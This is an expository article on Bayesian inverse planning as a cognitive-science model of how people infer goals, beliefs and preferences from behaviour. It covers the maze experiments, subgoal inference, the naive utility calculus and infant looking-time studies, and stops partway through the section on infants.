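# Bayesian inverse planning as a model of how people explain behaviour

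## What inverse planning is and the ideas it builds on

Bayesian inverse planning is a family of models in cognitive science that describe how people explain one another's behaviour. The models treat explanation as inference. An observer assumes that other people act more or less sensibly on what they want and believe, and works backwards from their actions to the wants and beliefs that best account for them. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who is walking along a street when she stops, turns round and runs back the way she came. An onlooker might think that she changed her mind about where to go, that she had just posted a letter and was hurrying to her next errand, or that she is simply erratic. All of these explanations fit her movements, but some seem likelier than others, and inverse planning is an attempt to calculate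 how much likelier.

Inverse planning also bears on AI, because people's goals and beliefs help produce the text, video and other records of human activity that some AI systems learn to predict. If such a system builds a world model (a learned representation of how its data come about), the parts of inverse planning that best predict human judgements are a first guess at what that model would have to contain to account for people.

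Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states a theory of mind. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the phrase in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees, as Baker (2012) recounts in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. The word "theory" fits because people can't see mental states, but posit them to explain and predict what they can see. Statisticians call this kind of quantity a latent variable. The classic test uses a story in which Sally leaves a marble in a box and goes out, and Anne moves it to a basket while Sally is away. When asked where Sally will look for the marble, most three-year-olds pick the basket, where it is. From about four or five, children pick the box, which requires them to represent a belief that they know to be false.

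### From moving shapes to a formal model

People attribute minds on very little evidence. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked one group of 34 only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but even she eventually called the large triangle "he". The other 33 saw living things, mostly people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story. Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully".

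Agreement on that scale suggests that the interpretations depend on the movements in some regular way, but it does not show how viewers get from the movements to the interpretations. Heider and Simmel traced some judgements to simple features of the motion. For example, the small triangle and the disc seem to belong together because they so often move together. They also stressed that viewers made the events into a story by finding causes for them. Researchers later turned both ideas into formal models.

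Such viewers might be doing what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. As quoted in the essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, his method is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will pursue its goals in the light of those beliefs. Inverse planning applies this method in reverse, starting from the action and looking for the beliefs and desires that would make it sensible. It does not depend on Dennett's further claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer in the full sense.

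György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues proposed a simpler version for infants, the teleological stance. It has three terms (the action, the goal and the physical surroundings) and one principle, that the action should reach the goal efficiently in those surroundings. An observer who knows any two of the terms can work out the third without considering the actor's beliefs. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe accepted the principle of efficiency but objected that Gergely and Csibra described the reasoning as close to deduction. Evidence about goals is usually ambiguous, and observers should become more confident as they see more of the behaviour.

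Computer scientists studied a similar problem in reinforcement learning, the task of finding behaviour that earns the most reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the task, starting from optimal behaviour and looking for the reward function that it maximises. Their main difficulty was that behaviour alone cannot identify the reward function, because a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal. They therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour does better than its alternatives by the widest margin. A person watching someone else can also use knowledge of what people usually want to narrow the possibilities.

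In 2005 the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combined these ideas in a model that joined a rational planner to probabilistic inference. According to Baker, some earlier programs for recognising plans used logic and could not handle uncertainty, while others used probabilities but had no model of planning, and so worked poorly in unfamiliar surroundings. The MIT model also restricted the candidate goals to kinds that people find natural, such as reaching an object, or reaching it by way of a particular spot. The 2009 paper tested models of this type on inferring goals in mazes. A later version, Bayesian theory of mind (BToM), infers beliefs and perceptions together with desires. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports the fullest test of it.

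### How the inference works

Every model of this type contains a forward planner, which takes the goals and situation of an actor (the person or thing whose behaviour needs explaining) and returns a probability for each possible action. To build one, the modeller describes the situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the effects of those actions, and their rewards or penalties. In a maze, the state consists of the positions of the walls, the objects and the actor, and every step carries a small penalty until the actor reaches the goal. Utility measures how good or bad an outcome is for the actor, and a perfectly rational actor always takes the action with the highest expected utility after penalties are included.

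Real people do not always take the best action, so the planner follows the softmax rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected value of the action)

The parameter β sets how consistent the actor is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the actor comes closer to taking the best action every time. Bayes' rule then turns the planner round:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

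The last term is the prior, the plausibility of the goal before the observer takes the actions into account. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if the actor had that goal. The forward planner supplies this probability. Multiplying the two terms, and rescaling so that the probabilities of the candidate goals add up to one, gives the posterior, the observer's new degree of belief in each goal.

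Here is the rule applied to the woman in the street, with invented numbers. Suppose an onlooker considers only two goals, a station ahead of her and her home behind her, and gives the station a prior of 0.9 because she has been walking towards it. A step towards her goal is worth 2 units more to her than a step away from it, and β is 1. The softmax rule then gives a step back a probability of 0.88 if she wants to go home and 0.12 if she wants the station. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.088 for home and 0.107 for the station, so one step back raises the probability of home from 0.1 to 0.45. A second raises it to 0.86. If the onlooker thought her more consistent, with β at 2, the first step alone would raise it to 0.86. With β at 0.5, the first step would raise it only to 0.23, because someone that erratic might well step back even if she wanted the station.

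An MDP assumes that the actor knows the whole state of the world. This rules out some of the best explanations of the woman's behaviour, for instance that she wrongly believes she left her phone in a café. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the actor sees only part of the state, holds probabilistic beliefs about the rest, updates them based on what she sees, and plans accordingly. BToM can attribute false beliefs, unlike the earlier MDP models, because it uses a POMDP as its forward planner.

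### The rival account: cues without a mind

Baker and colleagues call inverse planning a model-based account because observers have a model of how mental states cause actions, and they invert it. In a cue-based account, observers read goals directly from movement without such a model. They learn associations between surface features of a movement and a judgement about the mover, such as "you want something because you reach for it". Using one such rule, an observer would judge the actor's goal to be whichever object it last moved towards.

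In many everyday cases this rule and inverse planning give the same answer. Baker and colleagues (2009) explain that the rule is a limiting case of inverse planning in which the actor may pick a new goal after every step, so earlier steps carry no information about the current goal. A rule that takes little computation can therefore approximate the full inference well, and an experiment in which both fit well does not favour either.

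The accounts make different predictions when the early part of a path matters or when the surroundings change. If a wall is removed, a model-based observer can work out which route is now efficient, while a cue-based observer has only associations from the old layout. Cue-based models are flexible, but they can need many fitted weights. In the 2017 study, Baker and colleagues had to fit 10 weights to make their cue-based model work in the first experiment and a new set of 48 in the second. BToM kept the same structure in both, with a refitted β.

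### Whose reasoning, and at what level

According to inverse planning, observers expect actors to plan well. This could be true even where actors plan badly, so the many cases psychologists have collected of people violating the standards of expected utility don't directly refute the theory. Baker and colleagues even count these cases in its favour. They argue that the violations are striking because observers credit themselves and others with too much rationality. This is suggestive at best, since a result can surprise people for other reasons.

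β likewise measures how consistent observers expect the actor to be, because researchers fit it to observers' ratings. Two of the 2009 experiments used the same set of paths, so the actors were no more erratic in the second, yet β in the best-fitting model fell from 2.0 to 0.5. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that scientists were unsure how the actors decided where to go, and the task of judging goals in hindsight may also have been harder.

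Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* that people have limited information, mental capacity and time, so an inference that assumes they are rational cannot fully recover their mental states. This is a serious problem for a machine that uses inverse planning to find out what somebody wants. It is less of a problem for the psychological theory, because human observers may well make the same mistakes as the model. A good fit to observers' judgements is therefore not evidence that those judgements are correct.

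A second limit is that the theory does not specify what procedure people use to infer beliefs and desires. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system: what it computes and why, which procedure it uses, and how the brain or machine physically carries out that procedure. Baker and colleagues claim, at the first or computational level, that observers' conclusions about beliefs and desires depend on each other in the way Bayes' rule requires. They do not claim that anyone considers every combination of belief and desire at once, although their own program does. A person might instead guess the beliefs, infer the desires from them, and then revise the beliefs. Exact planning in a POMDP is intractable in general, so people must be using some shortcut. Showing that people cannot do the full calculation would therefore not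 refute the theory, but finding that their judgements differ systematically from its predictions would.

### How researchers measure fit

In a typical experiment, participants see a few dozen short scenes and rate how likely each goal or belief is in each scene. The researchers average the ratings across participants and compute the correlation r between these averages and the model's predictions. An r of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and an r of 0 means no linear relation.

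Correlation can be high even when a model's predictions differ from people's ratings. If people's average ratings for three goals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a model predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, r is exactly 1, although the model's predictions are far less confident. Averaging can also hide disagreement between participants. If half are certain of goal A and the other half are certain of goal B, the mean is the same as if everyone were undecided, so a model that predicts indecision will fit the mean perfectly without matching any participant's judgement.

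Models also differ in how many adjustable parameters they have, and a model with more of them can fit the noise in a particular set of ratings. Cross-validation guards against this by fitting the parameters on some scenes and testing the predictions on others. In the 2017 study, Baker and colleagues split the scenes at random 100,000 times. For each split, they fitted each model to one part and correlated its predictions with the ratings in the other. They reported the median correlation.

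The highest r a model can reach is limited by noise in the participants' ratings, which no model can predict. To estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, researchers can split the participants into two random halves and check how well the mean ratings of one half predict those of the other, with a correction for the smaller groups. A correlation of 0.78 is close to the best possible result if the ceiling is 0.80, but poor if it is 0.98.

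Even a correlation close to the ceiling is weak evidence for a model unless an alternative model does worse. The alternative may be a cue-based model or a lesioned model, which is a copy of the full model with one component removed. In the first of the 2009 maze experiments, the best inverse planning model reached a cross-validated r of 0.97, and a rule that uses only the actor's latest move reached 0.96. Nearly all the evidence that separated them came from a small set of paths on which the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier ones were not.

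## Inferring a goal from a path

The 2009 maze experiments tested the simplest complete version of inverse planning, in which the observer infers a goal but no beliefs. Observers watched a dot move across a grid towards one of a few marked places and judged which one was its goal.

### From a maze to a probability

The grid in the first two experiments was 17 squares wide and 9 high. In Baker and colleagues' MDP, the actor can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares that isn't blocked by a wall, and every move succeeds. A move up, down, left or right carries a penalty of 1, and a diagonal move carries a penalty of √2, which is its length. Standing still also carries a penalty of 1, so the actor cannot avoid penalties by waiting, and the best plan is the shortest path to the goal.

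For each candidate goal, the forward planner then works out how good each move would be:

Q(move, goal) = −(cost of the move + expected cost from the new square to the goal)

To find the expected costs, a computer starts with a guess for every square and repeatedly corrects it from the figures for the neighbouring squares until they stop changing. In the 2005 version of the model, Baker and colleagues calculated the cost for an actor that keeps choosing its moves by the softmax rule, mistakes included, so an erratic actor has a longer expected journey than a consistent one. The softmax rule turns these values into a probability for each move, P(move | goal), and Bayes' rule combines the probabilities of all the moves so far:

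P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × P(first move | goal) × P(second move | goal) × …

Take an actor in the middle of a corridor, with goal A five steps to the left and goal B five steps to the right. It can step left or right, and to keep the sums easy, assume that it will take the shortest route after the next step. If its goal is A, a step to the left costs 1 and leaves four more, a total of 5. A step to the right costs 1 and leaves six, a total of 7. With β at 1, the probability of a step to the left is

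exp(−5) / (exp(−5) + exp(−7)) = 0.88

If its goal is B, the two totals swap and the same step has a probability of 0.12. With equal priors, one step to the left therefore gives A a probability of 0.88. Each step multiplies the odds on A by e², or about 7.4, so a second step raises the probability to 0.98. With β at 0.25, each step multiplies the odds by only 1.65, and two steps raise the probability of A to only 0.73.

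Only the difference between the totals matters. The answer would be the same if each goal were fifty steps away, and a step that suits both goals equally well would not change the odds. Researchers still use this method with few changes. For example, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies the softmax rule to an estimate of the cost of the best plan after each action, then inverts the result with Bayes' rule.

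### Four assumptions about goals

The corridor example assumes that the actor has one goal and keeps it, an assumption Baker and colleagues called M1. Under M1, any departure from the shortest path has to be a mistake, so the woman who turns round in the street can only be erratic. They compared M1 with two richer assumptions. In M2, the actor may change its goal, with probability γ after each move, so the woman may have changed her mind. In M3, the actor may have a subgoal, a place it wants to visit on the way to its final goal, so she may have gone to post a letter first. The prior probability that the actor has a subgoal is κ.

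The fourth candidate, H, is a cue-based rule based only on the actor's latest move. It is a limiting case of M2, so the same formulas apply.

Suppose the actor in the corridor takes three steps towards A and then one back towards B. Assume that β is 1 and that, in M2, the actor has a one in four chance of switching to the other goal after each step. After the third step, the probability that the goal is A is above 0.99 under M1, 0.95 under M2 and 0.88 under H. After the step back, it is still 0.98 under M1 but falls to 0.26 under M2 and 0.12 under H. Under M3, another possible explanation is that the actor wanted to visit the spot where it turned on its way to B.

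### Judging goals during and after a path

The participants in all three experiments came from MIT's subject pool. Baker and colleagues told them that the dots were intelligent aliens, so they did not have to decide whether they were watching an agent. In the first experiment, each clip showed an alien moving towards one of three goals, marked A, B and C, and ended before the alien arrived. Participants chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it. In the second experiment, they saw a longer path with an earlier point marked, and rated how likely the alien was to have had each goal in mind at that point. In the third, they predicted a new path. The table gives the cross-validated correlation of each model's predictions with the average ratings.

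| Task | Participants | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal, path unfinished (99 stimuli) | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal, in hindsight (95 stimuli) | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new starting point (32 ratings) | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

H comes so close to M2 in the first experiment because most of the clips look like the first three steps in the corridor. An actor taking the shortest path to one goal has usually just moved towards it, so its latest move and its whole path indicate the same goal.

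The exceptions come from clips in which the wall had a gap. Goals A and B were in the upper and lower right corners, the actor started on the left, and a wall rose from the bottom edge between the actor and the goals. When the wall was solid, the actor had to go over the top to reach either goal, so that path revealed little about which goal it was heading for. When the wall had a gap, the shortest route to B went through it, so an actor that went over the top anyway was probably not heading for B.

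Just after the actor cleared the wall, its latest moves were about equally consistent with goals A and B, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. M1, M2 and M3 also gave A the higher rating because they use the whole path, while H gave the two goals nearly equal ratings. On some paths the actor then turned clearly towards B, and participants switched to B at once. The ratings from M2 and H also switched to B, M3's switched only weakly, and M1's were still higher for A. Only M2 matched participants both before and after the turn. All of H's large errors, and most of M1's and M3's, came from these clips.

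This is good evidence that observers use the early part of a path and consider the routes the actor could have taken. It is weaker evidence against cue-based models in general, because H is about the simplest one possible. A richer set of cues could include "walked past a gap". M2 also performed only slightly better than H overall (p = 0.03).

The fitted parameters reflect how each model accounts for detours. M1 could explain them only as mistakes, so it fitted best with a more erratic actor (β = 0.5). M2 could explain some of them as changes of goal, and fitted best with β = 2. However, the fit is not very sensitive to β. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (2007) reports an earlier analysis of experiments with this design, with the labels M2 and M3 swapped. With γ at 0.25, its model with changing goals correlated with people's ratings at between 0.92 and 0.98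 for every β tested from 0.25 to 4. A high correlation therefore does not establish how much consistency observers attribute to an actor.

In the second experiment, M1 and M3 failed because they give each path a single explanation. They therefore predict the same rating at every marked point along it, whereas people's ratings changed from point to point. M2 combines the moves before and after the marked point, and gives less weight to distant moves because the goal may have changed in between. The best value of γ rose from 0.25 to 0.65, which means that people inferred changes of goal more readily in hindsight. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have encouraged this, because asking what goal an alien had in mind at one moment suggests that it might have had another goal at a different moment.

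M3's very low score on hindsight judgments also depends on how the modeller builds M3. In the 2007 analysis, which had the same numbers of participants and stimuli, the version with subgoals reached 0.78, still far below the 0.95 of the version with changing goals.

### Predicting a new path

The third experiment focused more on subgoals. Participants watched an alien travel to a single marked goal, sometimes through a particular unmarked square. They then saw two possible routes from a new starting point, one straight to the goal and one through that square, and rated which the alien was more likely to take. Each participant did this four times in each of eight conditions, with one more example path each time.

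These ratings are stronger evidence that observers represent a goal. In the first experiment, a participant could do quite well by noticing where the dot was heading. In the third, the alien had not yet moved from the new starting point, so there was no heading to notice. To predict its route, an observer needs some description of what the alien wants that still applies from the new starting point, and some way of turning that description into a route. M3 supplies both. It infers a goal, possibly with a subgoal, and passes it back to the forward planner. The prediction averages over the goals that remain possible:

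P(new path | old paths) = the sum over goals of P(new path | goal) × P(goal | old paths)

M1 can plan from a new starting point, but it cannot represent a subgoal, so it always predicts the direct route. M2 and H treat each bend as an arbitrary change of goal and predict more such changes. The comparison with M2 and H is less impressive than it looks from the numbers, because neither model was suited to this kind of prediction and Baker and colleagues had to extend both before they could make one.

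A better rival would be a rule of thumb such as "the alien will pass through any square that all its earlier paths had in common". This rule would give the right answer in most conditions, but it would fail where a wall stood between the alien and its goal. There, the example paths all passed through the same square only because the wall forced them to bend, and participants did not infer a subgoal. The conditions with a wall and direct paths are therefore the most informative in the experiment, because an observer must consider whether the wall already explains the bend.

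### Why observers don't see subgoals everywhere

With enough subgoals, an observer using M3 can explain every wobble in a path as deliberate, a problem that M1 does not have. Someone who drifts across the pavement while walking home from work might have wanted to visit each spot on the way, but people don't infer this. Bayesian inference avoids the problem without a special rule, because it favours simple goals until there is enough evidence for more complex ones.

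The grid in the third experiment, for example, had 136 squares (17 by 8). Suppose an observer thinks it as likely as not that the actor has a subgoal, and that each square is equally likely to be that subgoal. The odds against any particular subgoal, compared with no subgoal, are then 136 to 1. Suppose also that each step of a detour is 7.4 times as probable if the actor has that subgoal as if it has none, as with the two goals in the corridor. A two-step detour multiplies the odds in favour of the subgoal by about 55, so the odds against it fall to about 2.5 to 1. If the actor makes the same detour again from a different starting point, the odds become about 22 to 1 in favour of the subgoal.

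In the third experiment, participants inferred a subgoal more strongly when the detour was longer and when more of the paths passed through the same square, as this logic predicts. M3 also matched how quickly their confidence grew from one trial to the next. It fitted best with κ at 0.6, and nearly as well with any κ up to 0.95. People's caution about subgoals can therefore come entirely from the large number of places where a subgoal could be, without any belief that subgoals are rare.

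In 2005, Baker and colleagues had included an additional preference for simple goals in their model and found the same gradual change of mind in a smaller study. They told 16 people that a mouse had learned to run more or less directly to a piece of cheese, then showed them four runs in each of two conditions. The first run was the same in both and led participants to expect the direct route. In one condition, the remaining runs were also direct. In the other, the mouse kept going through the same unmarked spot, and participants became more confident after each run that it would do so again.

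The 2005 paper also connects this preference to work with infants. Gergely and his colleagues had shown infants an adult who switched on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. If her hands were free, most of the infants used their own foreheads when they got the box a week later. If she had been using her hands to hold a blanket around herself, most of them pressed it by hand. When her hands were free, nothing in the situation explained why she used such an inefficient method, which suggests that the method was part of the goal. Baker and colleagues gave their model a maze version of this contrast, showing it the same curved paths with and without a wall that explained the curves. After seeing the paths with the wall, the model favoured a direct path in a new test. After seeing them without the wall, it inferred a subgoal and favoured a curved path. These results match the direction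 of the infants' responses but not the proportions.

A later experiment tested the preference for simple goals against rules of thumb similar to the one above. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, described a warehouse in which workers collect items on their way to a delivery point. Each job had one or more lists of up to three items, and the worker followed one of them on each trip. Workers could also pick up extra items if this added no steps. The 29 participants saw eight trips for each of 22 jobs and worked out how many lists the job had and what was on them.

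The model does not fix the number of subgoals in advance. Each trip either follows a list already inferred from other trips or requires a new one. The prior gives an existing list a weight equal to the number of other trips that follow it, and gives a new list a weight of 0.015. If the other seven trips all share one list, the prior probability that the eighth needs a new one is about 0.2 per cent, so it would take strong evidence to infer one.

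The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the proportion of participants who chose each list. The correlation was 0.64 for a version of the model that interpreted each trip separately, and so did not favour reusing a list. It was 0.50 for a rule of thumb that listed everything the worker could have collected on each path, and 0.27 for another that used the proportion of paths passing through a given set of items. The workers could choose at most one item from each of three rows of three, which makes 63 possible lists, of which only one or two were right. Most of the proportions must therefore have been close to zero, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, but this applies equally to all four methods.

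In one of the jobs, every trip took the shortest route to the delivery point, so the worker never made a detour. The participants and the model still inferred two lists, one containing only item 1 and the other only item 3. Several shortest routes were available, and it would have been a coincidence for the worker to keep choosing ones that passed those two items. A detour is strong evidence for a subgoal, but observers can also infer one from repeated choices among equally short routes.

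### What the maze experiments leave open

The 2009 experiments involved 55 people in all. Averages over 16 raters can be fairly stable, but the participants were students and others from one university's subject pool, which is not a broad sample. Larger studies have since found that the basic approach also works in other tasks, though some of its assumptions do not hold.

Earlier models usually gave every goal the same prior probability. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, checked this assumption in a preregistered test with 95 participants. They used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. Before the player made any move, participants judged which of two goals the player had, and they leaned towards the one that was easier to reach. Zhang and colleagues modelled this preference with a formula that defines a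 goal's difficulty as the length of its shortest solution plus 5, and makes each goal's prior proportional to the difficulty of the other. If one goal is 5 steps away and the other 15, for example, the nearer one gets a prior of 20/30, or 0.67. Across 20 maps, the formula correlated with people's ratings at 0.91.

Once people saw an informative move, it affected their judgements much more than the prior did. In one set of maps, only one of the two goals was achievable, and people initially gave it a probability of 0.56. This rose to 0.81 if the player moved towards it and fell to 0.24 if the player moved towards the impossible one. The choice of forward planner also affected the model's fit more than the choice of prior. A planner that searches a limited way ahead and then moves fit better than one that works out the whole solution first. The comparison somewhat favoured the limited planner,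 because in two of the three types of map Zhang and colleagues had designed the moves to be equally good for both goals, so the full planner could not be used to distinguish the goals.

In 2009, Baker and colleagues left open whether observers have a theory of how people plan or imagine themselves in the actor's place and use their own planning. They suggested measuring how observers plan and then inverting that. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues did something close to this by replacing the planner with their participants' own earlier solutions to the same puzzles. The result matched people's judgements well, as expected if observers use their own planning, but the artificial planner with limited search did at least as well, so the question remains open.

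Baker and colleagues also gave their maze models information that observers in everyday life have to find for themselves. They marked the possible goals with letters and supplied the cost of each move, which the participants were not told. People often have to think of the possible goals themselves, as when they guess which word someone is spelling with lettered blocks, a task that Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) model in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. Distance is a natural measure of cost for a dot in a maze, but it captures little of the effort of a person who has two hands and has to contend with gravity.

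Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, replaced the dot with a simplified human body and added a physics simulation to the planner. In their first experiment, 60 participants saw arrangements of toy blocks. In some trials they saw the first action and judged which of two final arrangements the builder wanted, and in others they saw the final arrangement and judged which of two first actions had led to it. The best first action can depend on physics, for instance when removing one block makes the blocks above it drop into the right place. The model measured effort by the energy of the movements, and its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.88. It did significantly better than a version without the physics and than rules based on how far the blocks had to move. It still did better than these alternatives when the researchers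 measured effort in other ways, such as by the length of the plan. The result extends inverse planning well beyond dots in mazes, but it covers only 17 distinct problems, and the researchers still supplied the candidate goals.

A harder criticism concerns the choice of goal prior. M2 fit best in the first two experiments and M3 in the third, so no single assumption about goals accounts for all three. In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argue that Bayesian models of the mind often owe their success to choices that researchers make after the fact. A blog post by researchers they criticised, *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)* (2014), distinguishes the charge that researchers pick the tasks on which their models do well from the charge that they adjust the model by hand for each task. Using M2 for one task and M3 for another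 is open to the second charge.

Baker and colleagues had already replied in 2009 that observers may infer what kind of goals actors have from the paths they see, just as they infer the particular goal. To check this, the researchers calculated how probable each model made the full set of paths in each experiment. In every experiment, the model that best fitted people's ratings also made the paths most probable. In the first, M2 made them about 16,000 times as probable as M3 did, and in the third, M3 led by a far larger factor. An ideal observer who had seen all the paths would therefore have chosen the same assumption about goals as the participants apparently did.

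This makes the choice of prior look less arbitrary, but the calculation identifies only the model that best fits people's ratings, not how well the others fit. In the first experiment, H made the paths less probable than any other model did, yet it fitted the ratings almost as well as M2. The calculation also uses all the paths together, whereas the participants saw them one at a time and had to start rating before they could know what kind of actors they were watching. A more direct test would show actors with regular subgoals to one group of people and actors who often change their minds to another, then ask both groups about the same ambiguous path.

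## Inferring what people value from costs, choices and relationships

The maze models infer which goal an actor has, but not how much the actor wants it. Every goal in a maze is worth reaching, so the actor only has to find an efficient route. Outside mazes, people also decide whether a goal is worth the effort, and the effort they make is evidence of how much they want it. Someone who crosses town to buy bread from a bakery probably likes that bread more than a customer who lives next door.

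Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, proposed that people explain one another's choices with a simple theory of this kind. In the theory, an actor estimates how rewarding an outcome would be, subtracts the cost of reaching it, and follows the plan with the highest utility, as long as that utility is positive:

utility = reward of the outcome − cost of the actions

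The naive utility calculus is called "naive" because it is ordinary people's own theory of choice. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compare it to intuitive physics, which is also too simple but works well in everyday life.

The observer's side of the model uses the softmax rule and Bayes' rule, as in the mazes:

P(rewards, costs | actions) ∝ P(actions | rewards, costs) × P(rewards, costs)

The unknowns are now quantities instead of labels such as A, B or C, and the observer's certainty about each one can vary.

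### What a single choice reveals

Suppose an orange is within easy reach, at a cost of 1, and an apple is on a high shelf, at a cost of 4. If a woman passes the orange and climbs up for the apple, then

reward of apple − 4 > reward of orange − 1

so the apple must be worth at least 3 units more to her than the orange. If she takes the orange, the inequality is reversed, and the apple could still be worth up to 3 units more. She may prefer oranges, or she may prefer apples but not enough to climb for one.

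An onlooker learns less about her preference when she takes the easy orange than when she climbs for the apple. Suppose the onlooker thinks that the reward of each fruit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that she will certainly take one of them. Before she moves, the chance that she prefers apples is 0.5. If she always takes the better option once effort is counted, climbing for the apple raises that chance to 1, while taking the orange raises the chance that she prefers oranges only from 0.5 to 0.66. With β at 1, so that she sometimes makes mistakes, the two figures become 0.98 and 0.67.

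Refusals, by contrast, reveal more when the action is easy. Someone who won't cross the room for a free orange can't want it much, but someone who won't cross town for one might still like oranges a lot. Observers can also work out costs from rewards. If a man loves apples but leaves one on a high shelf, climbing is probably hard for him.

These inferences all depend on knowing either the rewards or the costs. The woman who climbed for the apple may love apples, or she may find climbing very easy. A single choice constrains only the balance of rewards and costs, which is a milder form of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in inverse reinforcement learning. An observer can reduce this ambiguity by watching the same person when the costs are different, or by relying on what is true of nearly everyone, such as that longer distances are more tiring.

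Some actions are rewarding in themselves, and some outcomes are costly. A hiker who takes the long way up a hill may enjoy the walk. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people treat actions as costs and outcomes as rewards by default, and consider other possibilities only when the default cannot explain the behaviour.

### Tests with adults and children

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment with adults in which an actor crossed a map with two kinds of terrain and could collect an orange package, a white package or neither on the way. The researchers varied the path and the positions of the packages and terrain across many maps. A detour around one kind of terrain suggests that it is hard to cross, and going out of the way across that terrain to fetch a package suggests that the package is valuable. In one example, the model inferred from a single path that the blue terrain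 was easier to cross than the pink and that the white package was worth more than the orange one.

*The naïve utility calculus*, a 2015 conference paper, reports that a model that infers costs and rewards jointly fits adults' judgements better than models that infer only goals. This is a fairly weak test, because a model that infers only goals has no estimate of how hard the terrain is for the particular actor. Baker and colleagues ran a related check in 2017 with a version of BToM that left out costs. In *Human Mentalizing as Rational Probabilistic Inference*, Zhang, Howes and Jokinen (2025) asked adults to infer an actor's preferences and costs together, then estimate how likely the actor was to behave in particular ways in a new setting. They also studied how combining several observations reduces people's uncertainty.

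The effort of searching for something can reveal a preference, as the distance someone travels can. If a child takes three toy frogs in a row out of a box of mostly ducks, she must have searched for them, and 20-month-olds who see this infer that she prefers frogs. They don't infer this when the box contains mostly frogs, because she could have taken three without looking. Psychologists had usually treated such statistical evidence separately from evidence about where people walk or reach. *The Naïve Utility Calculus unifies spatial and statistical routes to preference*, which also tested adults, argues that both kinds of inference follow from the assumption that people maximise utility.

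Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also tested young children in tasks where counting choices gives the wrong answer. A puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, but chose cookies when the cookies were closer. It had picked each snack once, yet five-year-olds judged that it preferred crackers. The children may just have ignored the choice where the cookies were closer, which is a simpler rule than weighing costs against rewards.

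A second task is harder to explain that way. One puppet liked crackers more than cookies, and another liked them equally. When the cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, both puppets took the cookies. The researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, and the children chose the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb. Because the puppets had behaved identically, the children must have combined what each one wanted with what it failed to do.

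Even two-year-olds consider how hard it is for someone to help when they judge that person's character. In another experiment, one puppet got a toy to play music on the first try and another needed several tries. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The toddlers still preferred to play with the more competent puppet, but they judged the less competent one to be nicer. Under the utility calculus, refusing to help is stronger evidence of not caring when helping would be easy.

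### Infants and the cost of actions

Infants cannot answer questions about preferences, so researchers measure how long they look at events. In a typical study, infants watch one kind of event repeatedly until they lose interest, a process called habituation. The researchers then show them two new events and usually interpret longer looking at one as a sign that it was unexpected.

In 1995, Gergely and his colleagues used this method with 12-month-olds. The infants watched a shape jump over an obstacle to reach another shape. The researchers then removed the obstacle, and the infants looked longer when the shape made the familiar but now unnecessary jump than when it took a new, straight path. Infants who had first seen the same jumps with the obstacle beyond the goal, where it blocked nothing, did not look longer at the jump.

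Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, pointed out that infants could pass this test without any idea of cost. They might know only that solid things block movement and that actors go straight to a goal when nothing is in the way. Liu and Spelke therefore kept an obstacle in their test. Twenty six-month-olds watched a red ball with eyes jump over barriers of three heights to reach a cone. Then a much lower barrier appeared, and the ball cleared it with either a low jump or a leap as high as its highest earlier one. The barrier blocked the straight path in both cases. The infants looked at the high leap for an average of 16.2 seconds and at the low jump for 11.4 seconds.

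A simpler explanation is that the infants might have learned only how far above a barrier this ball jumps, since it cleared every barrier by the same margin during habituation and the low jump kept to that margin. This explanation fits less naturally with another of the three experiments, in which the barriers were beyond the goal during habituation and the ball made the same leaps for no reason. When a barrier then blocked its way, the infants still expected the low jump, even though the ball had never acted efficiently before.

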